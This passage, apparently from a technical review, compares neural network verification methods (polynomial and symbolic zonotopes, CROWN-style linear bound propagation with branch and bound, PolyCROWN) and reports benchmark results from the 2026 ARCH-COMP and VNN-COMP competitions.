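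For ReLU controllers, the main alternative was JuliaReach, which uses Taylor models for the physical system and zonotopes for the network. It loses dependencies between variables when it converts one representation into the other. JuliaReach took 2,040 seconds on TORA, an oscillating cart, compared with 13 for polynomial zonotopes, and 93 seconds compared with 3 on the unicycle model of a car. It was faster on cruise control with a ReLU network, taking 1 second compared with 2.

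The running times for the competing tools come from three earlier papers. The advantage is that each tool's developers chose its settings, but the tools ran on different machines, so only large differences in running time mean much.

### How far linear links go

Trapiello and colleagues use symbolic zonotopes, which are ordinary zonotopes whose factors keep their identifiers through the network and the physical system. These sets preserve linear links around the whole loop but no products of factors. Using them on a laptop, Trapiello and colleagues proved the requirements for TORA, the unicycle and cruise control without splitting. The TORA calculation covered 20,000 time steps in 1.5 seconds.

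These proofs cover a discretised system, which moves in time steps rather than continuously, and the step size can affect whether it stays safe. With one-second steps, the TORA model became unstable and broke the safety limit after three seconds, but it stayed safe with steps of 0.01 or 0.001 seconds. The run times for these proofs are therefore not directly comparable with those of tools that enclose the continuous motion.

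Symbolic zonotopes accumulated too much error to prove either safety or a violation for a double pendulum whose four state variables each started anywhere in [1, 1.3]. Trapiello and colleagues give this as a reason for moving to polynotopes, the polynomial version of symbolic zonotopes.

For ReLU, polynotopes use a different quadratic from the closed form of Kochdumper and colleagues. The polynotope quadratic's error is at most three eighths of a linear approximation's if neither end of the input interval is more than twice as far from zero as the other. On [−2, 2], it is x²/4 + x/2 + 1/8, as in the earlier comparison, and its error band is half as wide as the closed form's.

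The published polynotope tests cover standalone networks with two inputs and two outputs. With 100 ReLU neurons per layer, the calculation took 0.18 seconds for one hidden layer and 3.3 seconds for four. It took less than a second for networks with seven to ten layers of ten neurons each. The enclosures followed curved output sets closely, but these tests don't show whether polynotopes would have solved the double pendulum.

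### The closed-loop competition of 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems that change over time. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe its latest round for neural network controllers, with 12 benchmarks and four tools. All tools ran on the same hardware, but each team chose its own settings.

CORA took part with polynomial zonotopes. CROWN-Reach combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the physical system, and JuliaReach still combines zonotopes with Taylor models. The table shows times in seconds for selected benchmarks, with the number of pieces in brackets where the authors report one:

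| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 65.6 (240) |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 (25) | 7.6 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 412 (split) | 135 (640) | not verified |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown |
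| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |

The quadrotor is the best case for polynomial zonotopes. It has 12 state variables, six of them uncertain at the start, and the network updates its commands 50 times. CORA finished about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which had to follow 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach could prove the requirement only for a starting set one hundredth as wide in each uncertain direction.

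The double pendulum is the strongest evidence for splitting the starting set. Symbolic zonotopes failed from the same set with a similar requirement, and CORA's polynomial terms did not settle the problem either. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both completed the proof by splitting the set. CROWN-Reach was also three times faster than CORA on the navigation task with a standard controller, where CORA had to split as well.

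Using a controller trained for robustness reduced CORA's time on the navigation task from 412 to 2.3 seconds, a larger effect than the choice of tool had on most of these benchmarks.

JuliaReach compares better with polynomial zonotopes in the new results than it did in 2022. On the unicycle, it took 31 times as long as polynomial zonotopes in 2022, but it is now slightly faster than CORA. On TORA with ReLU neurons, it took 157 times as long in 2022 and now takes about seven times as long. Part of the change comes from running both tools on one machine and part from better software. Revising JuliaReach's Taylor-model libraries alone cut its TORA time from 232 to 66 seconds between the 2025 and 2026 rounds.

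The fourth tool, immrax, is hard to compare because it models the controller as reacting continuously instead of at fixed intervals. The single pendulum violates its requirement under that assumption, but the other three tools proved the requirement for the benchmark as written.

On two benchmarks, no tool proved the requirement for the whole starting set or found a violation. The first, spacecraft docking, has a nonlinear safety condition in which the permitted speed depends on the distance to the other craft. CORA's enclosure exploded in size, although simulations looked stable. In the second, CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and the controller acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, or 500 cycles. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent control steps loosen the enclosures. CORA proved the requirement only for a starting set shrunk to 40 per cent of its width in each of four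 dimensions, or under 3 per cent of its volume.

The controllers in the competition are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The competition therefore tests how well a tool handles repeated interaction, but provides little evidence of how well it handles large networks.

### A single pass through the aircraft networks

For open-loop verification, Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method with 13 competition tools on five test cases, each pairing an aircraft network with a property to verify. They ran their method on the competition's machine and took the other tools' times from the 2021 and 2022 competition results.

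With recursive splitting of the input set, polynomial zonotopes took 0.16 to 0.43 seconds per pair and were the fastest on one of the five pairs. On the other four, nnenum was the fastest, at 0.05 to 0.08 seconds. Nnenum propagates star sets, which are convex sets defined by linear inequalities on their factors. The CROWN entry took 0.35 to 1.37 seconds.

The method could keep up with the best tools on a problem with five inputs. Kochdumper and colleagues themselves selected five of the benchmark's 186 pairs as a representative excerpt.

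### Linear bound propagation with branch and bound

CROWN and its successors don't build an enclosure of the output set. They start with the quantity that has to stay positive, such as the difference between two scores, and work backwards to the inputs:

1. Bound each ReLU neuron whose input x can take both signs between two lines. On [l, u], the upper line is u(x − l)/(u − l), and the lower one is λx for some λ between 0 and 1.
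2. Write the quantity as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs.
3. Replace each output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and with its upper line if it is negative. The result can't exceed the true value.
4. Insert the layer's weights and constants, which gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs. Repeat step 3 for that layer, and continue back to the inputs.
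5. Compute the minimum of the final linear function over the input box.

Suppose two neurons both receive x in [−1, 1], and the next layer subtracts the second output from the first. The true difference is always 0. The steps above give the lower bound

λx − (x + 1)/2

whose minimum is −1 for λ = 0 and −0.5 for λ = 0.5. The choice of slope therefore matters, and α-CROWN searches for good slopes with gradient methods.

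Branch and bound closes the remaining gap. The verifier picks a neuron and splits on whether its input is negative. In the example, both outputs are 0 in the negative case and both equal x in the other, so the bound becomes exactly 0 in each. The verifier drops every case it has proved, splits the others again, and stops when no cases remain or when it finds an input that violates the property.

Without splitting, ordinary zonotopes give a lower bound of −0.5 for the same two neurons, and the closed-form quadratics give a tighter bound of −0.25. However, a single split makes the zonotope bound exact.

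ReLU suits this approach because one split makes a neuron exactly linear in each case, which never happens with a sigmoid. A network with v neurons can still require up to 2^v cases, so the method relies on proving most of them early. The method also suits graphics processors because its backward pass consists mainly of matrix multiplications and stores one coefficient per neuron for each quantity being bounded, however deep the network is. All cases use arrays of the same size, so a processor can bound many at once. A polynomial zonotope gains terms with every nonlinear layer and takes more computation to bound.

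### The open-loop competition of 2026

VNN-COMP is the main competition for verifying single passes through a network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes its latest round, whose regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, and each benchmark contributed up to 100 points to the final score.

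| Place | Tool | Score | Properties proved | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 |

CORA placed sixth using ordinary zonotopes, so its rank doesn't measure how well polynomial zonotopes perform. Its team ran the competition entry on a graphics processor and split both the inputs and the neurons. The same group thus uses polynomial zonotopes for closed loops and the simpler sets for large single passes. CORA trails the winner, α,β-CROWN, partly because it covered fewer benchmarks. The organisers count 13 for CORA and 24 for α,β-CROWN, which gives scores of about 81 and 98 per counted benchmark.

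Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. Both use the same library for linear bounds, including the search for good slopes, but SuperSimple has no branch and bound. It proved 544 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Splitting may not account for the whole difference, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and α,β-CROWN has further refinements.

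Zonotopes are also still competitive. PyRAT came third using several kinds of zonotope with branch and bound. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding agent, combines zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds.

The rules make the results easier to compare than run times copied from papers. All tools ran on cloud machines of equal cost, although teams could choose between machine types. The teams also supplied their own parameters, proposed many of the benchmarks and voted on which benchmarks counted in the regular track.

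Even the winning method, α,β-CROWN, failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 robustness tasks within 1,000 seconds each in one researcher's test. The tasks covered six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, and on one of these networks 14 per cent of the tasks timed out.

### Polynomials inside bound propagation

In the appendix to *Abstract Interpretation of ReLU Neural Networks with Optimizable Polynomial Relaxations*, Kern and Sinz combine the two approaches. Their verifier, PolyCROWN, works backwards with linear bounds to the second layer, then inserts polynomial bounds for the first. It stores the polynomials as generators with an exponent matrix, the format of sparse polynomial zonotopes.

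The verifier also optimises the polynomials. Whatever the coefficients, it can make a polynomial a valid upper or lower bound on ReLU by shifting it up or down far enough. Gradient methods can therefore adjust the coefficients freely, as α-CROWN does with the slopes of its linear bounds.

Kern and Sinz tested PolyCROWN on image classifiers in which only the pixels of a small patch could change. They report that it verified more cases and gave tighter bounds than leading methods for linear bound propagation.

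PolyCROWN's running time depends strongly on the number of free pixels. For networks with two to six hidden layers of 256 neurons, each pass was faster than a pass of α-CROWN up to a limit of 19 to 30 free pixels, depending on the network. Beyond that, PolyCROWN's time rose while α-CROWN's stayed almost constant. A PolyCROWN pass took 0.07 to 0.39 seconds on average with 50 free pixels and 19 to 47 seconds with 500. The experiment used 20 passes to optimise the coefficients, which adds up to 6 to 16 minutes per image with 500 free pixels.

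The number of monomials accounts for this. A quadratic in 25 variables has at most 351 terms, while one in 500 variables can have 125,751. The control systems on which polynomial zonotopes do well have at most 12 state variables.
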